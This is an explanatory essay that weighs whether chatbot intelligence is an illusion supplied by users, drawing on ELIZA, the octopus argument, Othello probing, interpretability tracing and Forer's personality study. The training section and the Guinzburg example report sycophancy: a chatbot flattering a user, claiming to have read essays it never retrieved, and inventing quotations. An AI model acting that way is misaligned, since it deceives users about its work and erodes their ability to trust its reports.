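# Is the Intelligence of Language Models an Illusion in the User?

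## What does it mean to call a model's intelligence an illusion?

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model trained further for conversation. People who use chatbots often feel that they have dealt with something intelligent. Some critics hold that the users themselves read this intelligence into text that a statistical procedure produced. The dispute goes back to the 1960s, when a short program called ELIZA gave some of its users much the same impression.

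In 2023, the web developer and writer Baldur Bjarnason offered two possible explanations for the apparent intelligence of language models. Either the technology industry has accidentally made the beginnings of a new kind of mind, which works on unknown principles and has no counterpart in biology, or the model has no intelligence and the illusion of it is in the user. Bjarnason had no doubt that it was an illusion, and compared a chatbot's hold on its users with a psychic's hold on an audience. Bjarnason (2026) reports in *Have I hardened against LLMs?* that his view has stayed roughly the same since then, and that he finds the technology useful only for a narrow set of purposes.

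### How a language model produces an answer

Part of Bjarnason's case rests on how the models work. Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of Spain?", the opening example in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026). Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. "Madrid" comes out, then "is", then "the", and so on until the network produces a marker that ends the answer.

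The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers set by training. In the first and longest stage of training, a program works through an enormous body of text. At each point it takes the probability p that the network gave to the token that comes next in the text, and computes a penalty of −log p. If the network gave "Madrid" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; at 0.9 it is 0.11. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. After this stage, the network continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may write an answer or five more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the web.

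The next stage is training on human ratings, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. Engineers train a second network on these comparisons to predict how a rater would score an answer, then adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted scores. The aim is a helpful and honest chatbot, but the procedure measures approval, and raters can approve of a wrong answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than be accurate. Stone and Stojnić trace it to this stage because non-expert raters often prefer an answer that backs up a mistaken user to one that disappoints.

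Their main example is a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She wanted help choosing essays to send to a literary agent and gave ChatGPT links to them. ChatGPT retrieved none of the essays, but its output included praise for one as "a stunning piece", an assurance that it was reading "every word", and quotations that she had never written.

Developers also train current models on problems whose answers a program can check. A pleasing tone does not raise a model's score on these problems, so an account of chatbot training based only on human ratings is incomplete.

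Bjarnason thinks this description of the mechanism supports the view that the intelligence is an illusion, since he finds nothing in a procedure for continuing text plausibly that would enable it to reason. This inference is weaker than it looks, because "predict the next token" describes the task on which engineers score the network and leaves open what computation the weights perform to score well. The only reliable way to predict the last line of a long, unfamiliar sum, for example, is to do the sum. We have to test networks to find out whether they learn procedures of that kind.

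### Three claims

People who call a model's intelligence an illusion may be making any of three claims:

- Weak claim: users tend to over-attribute understanding to language models, that is, to credit them with more than they have.
- Evidential claim: a user's impression that a model is intelligent or useful is poor evidence that it is.
- Strong claim: there is no intelligence in the model, and the user's interpretation supplies all that appears.

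Suppose, as a simplification, that intelligence could be measured on a single scale. Let T be the amount a system has and A the amount its user credits it with. The weak claim is that A is usually greater than T. The evidential claim is that A is poor evidence of T. The strong claim is that T is zero.

An everyday exchange, which Stone and Stojnić take from the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, shows how these differ. Klein needed a camp for his children on two odd days when the usual ones were closed. He gave GPT-5 the children's details and got back almost a dozen options. All of the camps existed, and he enrolled the children in one of them. He wrote that GPT-5 was the first AI system that "feels like an actual assistant".

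Suppose most parents who do this imagine more behind the screen than there is, perhaps a helper with some idea of what a bored eight-year-old is like. The weak claim is then true of them. But suppose they are also impressed when the camps turn out to be real and suitable, and annoyed when they do not. The evidential claim is then false, because their impressions, though too favorable, still rise and fall with the quality of the lists, much as a bathroom scale that adds two kilos still shows which of two people is heavier.

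If instead the parents never check anything, a neat list of invented camps would please them just as well, so their satisfaction is worthless as evidence of the system's intelligence. But the system may still have matched ages, dates and opening times intelligently, even though the parents could not tell. Similarly, a teacher who praises every proof may still have pupils who can do mathematics. So the evidential claim can be true while the strong claim is false.

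The reverse inference does hold, or nearly so. If T is zero, every user who sees intelligence overestimates it, and the impression of intelligence is no guide to anything in the model. Someone who holds the strong claim can still believe Klein about the camps, because something can be useful without being intelligent, as a telephone directory is.

Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. To support the weak claim, researchers have to measure what users credit a system with and, independently, what it can do. A survey of users' opinions supplies only the first measurement. To test the evidential claim, they have to find out whether users' impressions follow measured results, preferably among users who do not know which system they are using. Bjarnason relies on this claim in *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do* when he calls it "next to impossible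 for individuals to assess the benefit or harm of chatbots" by trying them out. He compares chatbots to medicines, whose uneven harms no single patient can discover by taking them.

If that is right, a sceptic's disappointing afternoon with a chatbot deserves as little weight as an enthusiast's delightful one. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), a set of slides that cites Bjarnason's writing, includes a dismissive verdict ("This sucks") among its examples of confirmation bias. It also notes that medical trials have to allow for the nocebo effect, in which patients who expect harm feel it, as well as the placebo effect.

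Evidence about users cannot establish the strong claim, because measuring A never shows that T is zero. The relevant evidence is either a result that comes out the same whoever is looking, such as a formal proof that passes a proof checker (a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules), or an examination of what goes on inside the network. Klein's camps are a modest example of such a result, because no amount of generosity on Klein's part could make a camp exist. A defender of the strong claim will answer that a search engine also returns real camps and that nobody calls it intelligent. That is a fair answer, and it moves the argument from what users imagine to what ought to count as intelligence.

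### ELIZA

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and described it in a 1966 paper. The program works from a script, which is a list of keywords with rules attached. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks back into questions. *ELIZA* includes the whole script, so anyone can follow a reply through the rules by hand. In the sample conversation, a patient types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program proceeds as follows.

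1. It scans from left to right for keywords and treats a comma as a boundary. There is no keyword before the comma, so it deletes "Well".
2. As it scans the rest, it exchanges first and second person. "My" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you", which leaves "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. "My" is also a keyword, so the program fetches the rules listed under it. One rule looks for "your" with a family word such as "mother" somewhere after it. "Boyfriend" does not carry the family tag, and the rule fails.
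4. The program tries the next rule, (0 YOUR 0), in which 0 stands for any number of words. This one matches. It cuts the sentence into three parts: nothing, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here".
5. The first reply template under that rule is (YOUR 3), meaning the word "your" followed by the third part. ELIZA prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE".

No step depends on what a boyfriend is. Later the patient brings up a mother and a father, and ELIZA prints a request for more about the family, a question about who else in the family takes care of the patient, the repeated phrase "your father", and a question about what else comes to mind about the father. These replies come from the four templates of the family rule, in script order, though they read like a therapist closing in on a theme. Near the end the patient types only "Bullies." The script has no such keyword, so the program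 prints a stored, reworked copy of an earlier sentence, with a question about whether this has anything to do with the boyfriend. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, writes that any continuity a reader finds in the conversation, apart from that last reply, is "entirely illusionary".

Weizenbaum deliberately cast ELIZA as a therapist. If a psychiatrist hears about a boat ride and replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The patient then also assumes that the psychiatrist has knowledge and insight. Weizenbaum calls all of these assumptions "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Jeff Shrager, the historian of the program, points out in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) that the illusion needs no abnormal lapse of mind, because it draws on the same interpretation that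 people use with each other all day. Weizenbaum was interested in the illusion before ELIZA. In a 1962 article on making a computer appear intelligent, which Shrager reprints in part, Weizenbaum joked that one could measure an AI program's success by multiplying the percentage of observers it fooled by the time they took to catch on.

The tendency to credit a simple conversational program with understanding is now called the ELIZA effect, and researchers still enter ELIZA in Turing tests, in which judges try to tell machines from people by typed conversation. Its first users' reactions are less well documented than the fame of the effect would suggest. In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum covers them in one sentence, writing that "some subjects" had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He gives no numbers or procedure, and then asks what experimental design would make such a test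 rigorous.

The best-known story comes from the 1967 paper. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as evidence of the illusion of understanding. But this is one incident, and she may have wanted privacy for other reasons. People who keep diaries also object to someone reading over their shoulder. According to the same paper, newcomers were told to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never leave the role, so the conversations partly show people following instructions.

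The more dramatic statements came later or secondhand. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, on how deeply people "became emotionally involved with the computer". In Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, an unnamed MIT professor recalls that people "did not understand they were talking to a computer", though the secretary, at least, did understand this. Experiments might have settled the question. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret machines, and describes a signed outline of the experiments he had in mind. As far as anyone knows, Weizenbaum never ran them. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel took up a similar question but never published the work. The remaining evidence is a handful of anecdotes, most of them from one witness with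 strong views.

### From ELIZA to language models

Even without the anecdotes, ELIZA shows that an impression of understanding can arise where there is none. Anyone can read the script, see that its rules work regardless of what "boyfriend" means, and still be tempted to see understanding in the printed conversation. This does not show that every such impression is mistaken.

Extending the illusion claim from ELIZA to ChatGPT requires showing that the same mechanism produces the impression of intelligence in both, which is doubtful. Stone and Stojnić think that ChatGPT actively encourages the ELIZA effect, but they also insist that it is not a simple system like ELIZA. ELIZA repeats the user's own words, and when the user gives it nothing to work with, it can say little beyond "Please go on". Klein's list contained names of camps that Klein had not typed. Repeating the user's words cannot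 explain those names, so an illusion theory of language models needs some other mechanism.

Weizenbaum did not think that machine understanding had to be an illusion. He wrote in 1966 that the crucial test is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told, and that keeping a conversation going does not prove understanding. ELIZA failed this test because it discarded nearly all of its input. By 1967 Weizenbaum had replaced it with a program of the same name that could calculate. A user typed in some rules about areas and diameters, stated that the radius of a ball was 10, and asked for the ball's area. The program asked whether it should treat the ball as a circle and, when the user said no, whether it should treat it as a sphere. It then printed 1256.6359, which is correct to two decimal places. Weizenbaum was willing to call this understanding because he held that all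 understanding, including that between people, is relative to some purpose.

The newer program was also worse at conversation. Given the sentence "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means", it would have printed that it did not understand, whereas DOCTOR might have kept the conversation going. A visitor who wanted a chat would probably have mistaken DOCTOR for the cleverer program.

A program like this fits neither of Bjarnason's options, a new mind or an illusion. Nobody would call it a mind, yet the user did not imagine the area of the ball. Language models may be a much larger case of the same thing, with real abilities that users misjudge because they are partial or follow an unfamiliar pattern. People judge each other by rules of thumb, for instance that someone who can discuss an essay fluently has read it. In Guinzburg's conversation, the model was fluent but had not done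 the reading. Users who rely on such a rule will credit a model with too much, so their impressions may well be poor evidence, but this does not mean the model has no intelligence at all.

Bjarnason could reply that such abilities are not intelligence, and that he has always accepted that the models have narrow uses. But then he and his opponents disagree about how much the models can do and what to call it, and an argument about the psychology of users will not settle either question.

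## Does the meaning come from the reader?

Language models may have some intelligence even if users misjudge them badly. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and various co-authors have approached this possibility by asking what meaning is and whether a network could ever get it from text. If it could not, any meaning a reader finds in a chatbot's answer has to come from the reader.

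Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller made half of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) in 2020. Bender, Gebru and colleagues added the rest in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). The combined argument is as follows.

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form (sounds, letters, signs) and something outside language. To understand an expression is to get from the form to that other thing.
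2. A language model's training data contains only form.
3. A system cannot learn what is not in its training data.
4. So a language model does not learn meaning, and does not understand what it reads or writes.
5. People make sense of any text by imagining someone behind it who has beliefs and intentions, whether or not anyone is there.
6. So the meaning that readers find in a model's output is their own contribution.

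The last line applies the strong claim to meaning. The argument depends heavily on the premise that a system cannot learn what is missing from its data, which sounds too obvious to need a defense. Bender told TIME that to expect otherwise is "expecting magic".

### The octopus

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers try to get across by using those expressions. To understand an expression e is to find the intent i that goes with it on a given occasion. These intents are about something other than language, as when someone who says "Open the window" has a window in mind.

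An expression also has a standing meaning, which it keeps from one occasion to the next. Bender's lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026) uses an example to distinguish this from the speaker's intent. Someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks a friend if it is raining. The friend says yes. The first person takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, and the friend objects that they never said that. The standing meaning of the answer is only that it is raining. The advice is the first person's guess about what the friend was trying to do, and it can't be looked up in a dictionary or grammar.

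Bender and Koller tell a story to show that form alone cannot lead to either kind of meaning. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

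The octopus handles small talk well. One day A sends instructions for a catapult that throws coconuts and asks how B's copy turned out. The octopus does not know what rope or coconuts are, but it has seen B greet other inventions with something like "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because A supplies all of the reply's meaning. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks for help. The octopus cannot say anything useful, and A discovers this too late.

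In the better-known Chinese room thought experiment, John Searle stipulates that the man's answers are perfect. The octopus gets caught, so its story implies a prediction about what a system trained on text will be unable to do. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and its continuations contained no useful advice. They also gave it the words "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 failed to complete the sum, and they argued that any pure language model would fail too. But in 2020 GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token, got every two-digit addition right in its developers' tests when the prompt included some worked examples.

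The catapult example has not held up either. *polly wants a better argument*, a critique of the parrot argument, points out that some models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult, and mentions benchmarks of practical questions, such as how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle.

A defender of Bender and Koller can reply that explaining how to build a catapult is different from building one. They wrote that a network's internal representations are insufficient to "correctly build a coconut catapult", and a text-only model has never handled rope. The person who follows the instructions supplies the rope, the coconut and the connection between the words and these things. But reading bad instructions charitably does not make them good, and someone who follows them will not end up with a working catapult.

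The story is persuasive partly because it does not separate two reasons the octopus might fail: it has overheard only two people, who had never discussed bears, and it has received only signals. Bender and Koller's argument requires the second reason to be enough by itself, but much of the story's persuasiveness comes from the first. An octopus that had tapped every cable in the world for a century would have overheard thousands of conversations about rope, tension and what to do when a bear charges.

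### What readers add

The premise about readers has better support. Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe conversation as a joint activity. Speakers keep track of what they share with their listeners, and listeners work out what a speaker was trying to convey with their words. People read strangers' writing in the same way, building a partial model of whoever wrote it. They cannot easily stop doing this when a machine produced the text, which is why the researchers say coherence is "in the eye of the beholder".

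The paper gives the example of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The Hebrew was fluent, so its readers assumed someone had meant it, though nobody had.

Another example is a passage that GPT-3 produced from a short prompt about a Russian mercenary group. It consists of questions and answers, and includes a biography of the group's commander, Dmitry Utkin. A reader may well imagine a knowledgeable author behind it and so overlook the false claim that Utkin held a seat in the Russian parliament. But the passage also correctly states that Utkin led the Wagner group and that the group operated in Syria. A reader's interpretation can account for the passage's coherence, but not for the truth of these statements.

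The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose study of ELIZA was never published, had already shown how much sense people can make of random answers. In an experiment described in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he told ten undergraduates that a psychiatry department was exploring new ways to give advice on personal problems. Each student described a problem to a "counselor" in the next room and then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions over an intercom. After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom and recorded comments in private. The counselor was an experimenter who read from a list of yeses and noes, in equal numbers, that Garfinkel had fixed in advance using a table of random numbers. Students who asked the same number of questions got the same answers in the same order, whatever their problems were.

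One Jewish student was worried about his father's attitude to his dating a girl who was not Jewish. He asked the counselor whether he should keep seeing her, and the answer was no. He found this interesting and thought that an outsider might see things he could not. Later he asked whether he should still date her if his father gave permission but secretly disliked the idea. The answer was yes, which surprised him, and he supposed that the counselor did not quite know what his father was like.

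All the students finished the series and summed up the advice without trouble. When two answers clashed, they decided that the counselor had learned more in the meantime or had a reason that would become clear later. They often used a later answer to work out what an earlier one had meant. Garfinkel thought everyone does this, including sociologists. In his view, people understand what they are looking at now by assuming what came before it and what will follow, and they often have to wait and see. Some students suspected a trick, but their suspicion tended to fade when the answers made sense, especially when the answers agreed with what they already wanted to do.

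The experiment shows that a person can find detailed, personal, consistent advice in answers that contain none. It had only ten students and no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how common this is. It also doesn't directly support the evidential claim, because no student received real advice. If some had, they might have rated it higher, and their impressions would then have had some value as evidence.

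Garfinkel's result is even harder to apply to chatbots. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, so nearly everything specific in the advice had to come from the student. The student's questions also supplied much of the meaning, since a yes makes sense as an answer to any yes-or-no question. If someone repeated the experiment with a chatbot and secretly shuffled its replies among the users, a parent who had asked about summer camps might receive a competent answer about somebody else's tax return, and most users would notice at once. Readers contribute a great deal to a conversation, but a long answer to an open question constrains their interpretation in a way that Garfinkel's yes-or-no answers did not.

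### Can text contain a model of the world?

The strong claim also requires that the model contribute no meaning of its own, whatever readers add. Bender, Gebru and colleagues say that nothing a language model produces is based on an intention to communicate, a picture of the world, or an idea of what the reader is thinking. They argue this is because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and the machine cannot do so.

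Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through this passage line by line and with sympathy. Salvaggio notes that the reason it gives is open to an easy objection, since much of the training data is people sharing thoughts with listeners, but answers that the data contains their words without the intent behind them. Salvaggio also accepts that a language model has a model of its own closed world, made of the way people speak, but distinguishes this from a picture of our world.

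But the way people speak depends on the world they speak about. Newspapers mention Dallas with Houston more often than with Boston, partly because Houston is closer. In 2009, the psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan used such patterns to estimate the latitudes and longitudes of American cities from newspaper text alone.

As a simplified case, suppose a text gives the distance between every pair of towns in a country. A learner can then find positions for the towns that match all these distances. The result is a map, though it may be rotated or mirrored, since neither changes the distances. The learner can correct this using a few sentences about which towns lie north or east of others. It can then work out routes that are not described in the text, but it still has no link between the label "Leeds" and the actual streets of Leeds.

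The argument conflates two things that a text-only learner might lack. The learner may well lack the link between words and things, which is what Bender and Koller mean by meaning, but it could still have a model of how those things are arranged. The training data contains information about where Leeds is, for example, and a system can combine such information into something that no single sentence contained. To find out whether networks do this, researchers have looked inside them.

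### The Othello network

Kenneth Li and colleagues provided the classic test in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), using the board game Othello. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares to trap lines of the opponent's discs, which then change color. The researchers trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move in records of games, each just a list of squares. They gave it no board, no rules, and no information that there were two players.

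After the model was trained on 20 million computer-generated games, about one in 10,000 of its top predictions was an illegal move. To check whether it had memorized games, the researchers trained another copy on data that excluded every game beginning with one particular opening move, then tested it on those games. It still almost never predicted an illegal move.

Li and colleagues then used a probe to look for the board in the network's internal state. At each move, that state at a given layer is a list of 512 numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read some fact off those numbers, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score w·h + b for each possible answer, where h is the list of activations and w and b are learned weights, and picks the answer with the highest score.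 They needed a slightly more flexible probe, which got about 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about a quarter wrong on a network with random, untrained weights.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A flexible probe might also calculate the board itself from activations that stored only the moves, since the list of moves determines the board completely. The poor result on the untrained network counts against this. So does a 2023 follow-up by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, who found that a linear probe works very well after all if researchers use it to identify which squares belong to the current player and which to the opponent, rather than which are black and which are white.

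To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues stopped the computation partway and adjusted the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, for instance from white to black. Then they let the computation finish. The predicted moves changed to match those that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the intervention. If the probe had merely picked up a by-product, the predictions should have stayed the same. The intervention worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, which the network could not have memorized.

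The Othello world is tiny, however, and its records are complete. Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less favorable result in 2024, when they trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks gave almost perfect directions, but when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' predictions, it contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed about 1% of the streets, accuracy in one test fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Correct predictions therefore do not by themselves establish a sound model of the world, because a network may have learned a patchwork that works until something unusual happens.

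### Tracing a language model's steps

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a chatbot rather than a network that plays Othello. They wanted to see the intermediate steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, reached its outputs.

Single activations are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for parts of the network, built from many more units, called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognizable thing, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers could then diagram which features raised or lowered the activity of others on the way to an output.

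When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model produced "Austin". Association alone could have led to this answer, since "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often occur together. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for state capitals to favor "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of features for California, the model produced "Sacramento" instead.

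That last step answers a worry raised by the example of Garfinkel's students, that researchers may be reading meaning into the features. Researchers decide that a feature stands for Texas by looking at the texts that activate it, and people are good at finding patterns in such collections. If the label were only an interpretation, we would have no reason to expect that swapping "Texas" for "California" would produce California's capital.

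The team found something similar in rhymed verse. The model had to follow a line that ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of the next line, and that line ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". A system that scores words one at a time can evidently prepare for words further ahead.

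These interventions show that a certain internal state affects the output in the cases tested, but they may push the network into conditions that never arise in normal use, and researchers may miss other routes to the same output. The substitute network is only an approximation. The researchers estimate that their method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among the successes. These results don't show how much of a chatbot's ordinary output depends on such steps and how much on shallow association.

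More recent work has not removed that uncertainty. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) conclude from their review of the field that some artificial neurons respond to specific concepts and that language models contain circuits for multi-step symbolic reasoning. They also write that the methods behind these findings remain far from explaining everything the models do. Their main objection to the skeptics is that a simple training objective does not imply a simple result, as the Othello network had already shown.

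### A model of the reader

Bender, Gebru and colleagues also deny that a language model's text is based on any model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio finds this denial the hardest to accept, because training on human ratings adjusts a model's output to an imagined reader. Salvaggio adds that human writers, too, only imagine their readers.

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children can keep track of another person's beliefs. In one, a character finds a bag labeled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the child has to say what the character expects to find in it. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that no model could have memorized them. GPT-4, a 2023 model, solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

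The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent. The character could now see the popcorn, yet GPT-3.5 often answered as if the label had fooled the character. A later study found that many such mistakes disappeared when the researchers spelled out that a person can see through a transparent bag. So the model may have been able to track the character's belief but failed to infer that the character could see inside the bag. That would fit Bender's view that text is a poor substitute for having seen things, but it counts against the stronger view that language models contain no model of anyone's beliefs.

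In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to read what an open chatbot from Meta had inferred about its user's age, sex, education and income. When they changed the activations for one of these attributes, the chatbot's answers changed too. Such inferences are crude compared with what friends know about each other, but they are still a model of the user, and that model was not created by the user reading the output generously.

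### A description or a prediction?

In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) still argues that chatbots, like ELIZA, only manipulate linguistic form, though she grants that today's chatbots are more complex. She writes that to make sense of language "we have to imagine a mind behind the text". With a chatbot, she says, we imagine one "that isn't there", and she calls the result a parlor trick.

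In a footnote, she offers an alternative to the claim that language models reason. On this hypothesis, the system models the distribution of word forms in text, and the people who test it interpret what it does as reasoning. She adds that test scores cannot establish an ability without a theory of how the system, as built, does better than chance.

Her demand for a theory is reasonable, and the tracing experiments are a first attempt to meet it. But her hypothesis treats two things as alternatives when both can be true. The Othello network was trained only to model the distribution of moves in written records, and it did so by keeping track of a board. A language model might similarly predict words partly by reasoning.

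Critics can use "stochastic parrot" purely to describe how engineers make these systems, without predicting what the systems can do. No experiment could then refute the description, but critics who retreat to it can't use it to predict that a model will fail at anything. Bender does make predictions from the term, as when she said in a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* that correct output is "just by chance".

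The term "stochastic parrot" has also narrowed in scope. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of the argument, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four co-authors of the 2021 paper, now distinguishes language models from "AI systems" and does not count AI systems as stochastic parrots. Products such as ChatGPT, which combine a language model with search and other software, would presumably count as AI systems.

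Bender and Koller's 2020 argument concerns training on form alone. They accepted that a system might learn some meaning from data that ties words to something else, such as computer code that comes with tests, which record what a program should return for a given input. They called this partial grounding. Many of today's models learn from images and sound as well as text, and developers train them on code that is run to see whether it works. Even if the octopus argument holds for a model trained only on text, it needs further premises to apply to these models.

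Salvaggio doubts that such additions change much. A chatbot connected to a live timetable can report whether a train has left, but it still receives that information as text. A dispatcher in a windowless office also receives it as text, yet knows where the trains are. A defender of the octopus argument will insist that the dispatcher is different because he or she has ridden on trains. The difference is real, but it is unclear how much it matters, since a passenger who asks whether the 9:15 has left will get an equally good answer from the chatbot or the dispatcher.

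Communicative intent is the hardest part of the argument to test with experiments on networks. Bender, Gebru and colleagues suggest recognizing it by asking whether the system, or the organization that runs it, is accountable for the truth of the output. By that test, a court could give a chatbot's output communicative intent by making its owner liable for errors, without any change to the network. Accountability matters a great deal to someone like Guinzburg, who received confident praise for essays the model had not retrieved and had nobody to hold responsible. But accountability depends on companies and courts, and doesn't determine whether the network is intelligent.

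## Do chatbots persuade the way psychics do?

If the intelligence of language models is an illusion, something other than ELIZA's repetition of the user's words must produce it. In *The LLMentalist Effect*, Bjarnason (2023) suggested cold reading, the technique by which a stage psychic seems to know a stranger's secrets. The psychic makes statements that would fit most people, and the stranger hears them as personal. This works because people tend to judge a statement accurate if they can relate it to themselves, a tendency called subjective validation.

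Bjarnason got the idea from Terence Eden's blog post *How much of AI's recent success is due to the Forer Effect?* (2023), which discussed a description of the journalist Martin Bryant by Microsoft's Bing chatbot. According to the description's second paragraph, Bryant sometimes makes unfair assumptions and could be more open to other views. Eden asked readers to reread this as if it were about them, and few people could honestly deny it. But the first paragraph mentioned Bryant's standing in the tech and media industry and a tweet about aliens invading Earth. Eden thought that paragraph was a reasonably good summary of Bryant, and it would fit hardly anyone else.

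### The six stages

Bjarnason lists several stock types of sentence that cold readers use. A psychic who asks "You don't play the piano?" can answer a no with "Didn't think so" and a yes with "That's what I thought". The psychic can also tell clients that they have both a trait and its opposite, such as being calm but able to get very angry. Some guesses are statistically likely to be right, such as a scar on the left leg or knee, which almost everyone has or used to have. A psychic can also make many guesses in a row, because the client will mostly remember the one that was right.

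Bjarnason divides a psychic's performance into six stages and finds a counterpart for each in the use of a chatbot.

| Stage | At the psychic's show | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Audience | Believers come, and most skeptics stay away. | Enthusiasts use chatbots most, and skeptics seldom return. |
| 2. Setting | Dim lights and publicity raise expectations. Everyone "knows" that spirits are hard to hear, which excuses mistakes. | Publicity raises expectations. Talk of "early days" and "hallucinations" excuses mistakes. |
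| 3. First contact | The psychic makes a statement that probably fits someone in a row, and somebody reacts. | The user types a prompt. Most users take the answer and leave, but some start a conversation. |
| 4. Test | The psychic asks a burst of specific-sounding questions and moves on if they fall flat. | The replies sound specific, and users who find them convincing carry on. |
| 5. Validation loop | Each reaction guides the next guess, and the client finds meaning in it. | Each plausible reply makes the user more certain that the chatbot understands. |
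| 6. Verdict | The client goes home believing in the psychic's powers. | The user comes away believing that the chatbot can reason. |

Bjarnason thinks AI developers discovered the psychic's technique by accident and fooled themselves, so he doesn't accuse them of fraud. He compares them to the many psychics who sincerely believe in their own powers because satisfied clients keep confirming them.

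The third stage limits the theory considerably. Bjarnason grants that most people take the first answer or reword the prompt until they get what they want, and that the effect never works on them. Ezra Klein's request for summer camps was probably this kind of exchange. If such users are impressed, the validation loop cannot be the reason.

In *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent and longtime critic of language models, called the comparison "Both damning and correct". Marcus already thought that the models' blunders and fabrications showed how limited they were, and had wondered why so many people took them seriously. The essay offers an explanation to readers who agree that the models are limited, but does much less to show that they are. Bjarnason nevertheless draws a very strong conclusion in *'The LLMentalist Effect',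 and other links*, a summary on his own site, where he credits chatbots with "zero actual intelligence", about as much as a random number generator has.

### Forer's classroom

The best-known evidence for subjective validation comes from Bertram Forer, a psychologist at a Veterans Administration clinic in Los Angeles. A nightclub graphologist had told him that reading character from handwriting must be scientific because clients confirmed the readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same confirmation blindfolded. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes how he then tried something similar on his introductory psychology class.

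Forer gave 39 students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Forer used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat them two places apart, so that nobody would see a neighbor's copy. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Forer had taken most of them from a newsstand astrology book.

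The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). One gave it a 2, four a 3, eighteen a 4 and sixteen a 5, for a mean of 4.26. On average they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. All but one accepted the statement about being self-critical. They accepted Eden's favorite, "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic", least often, with only 12 marking it as true.

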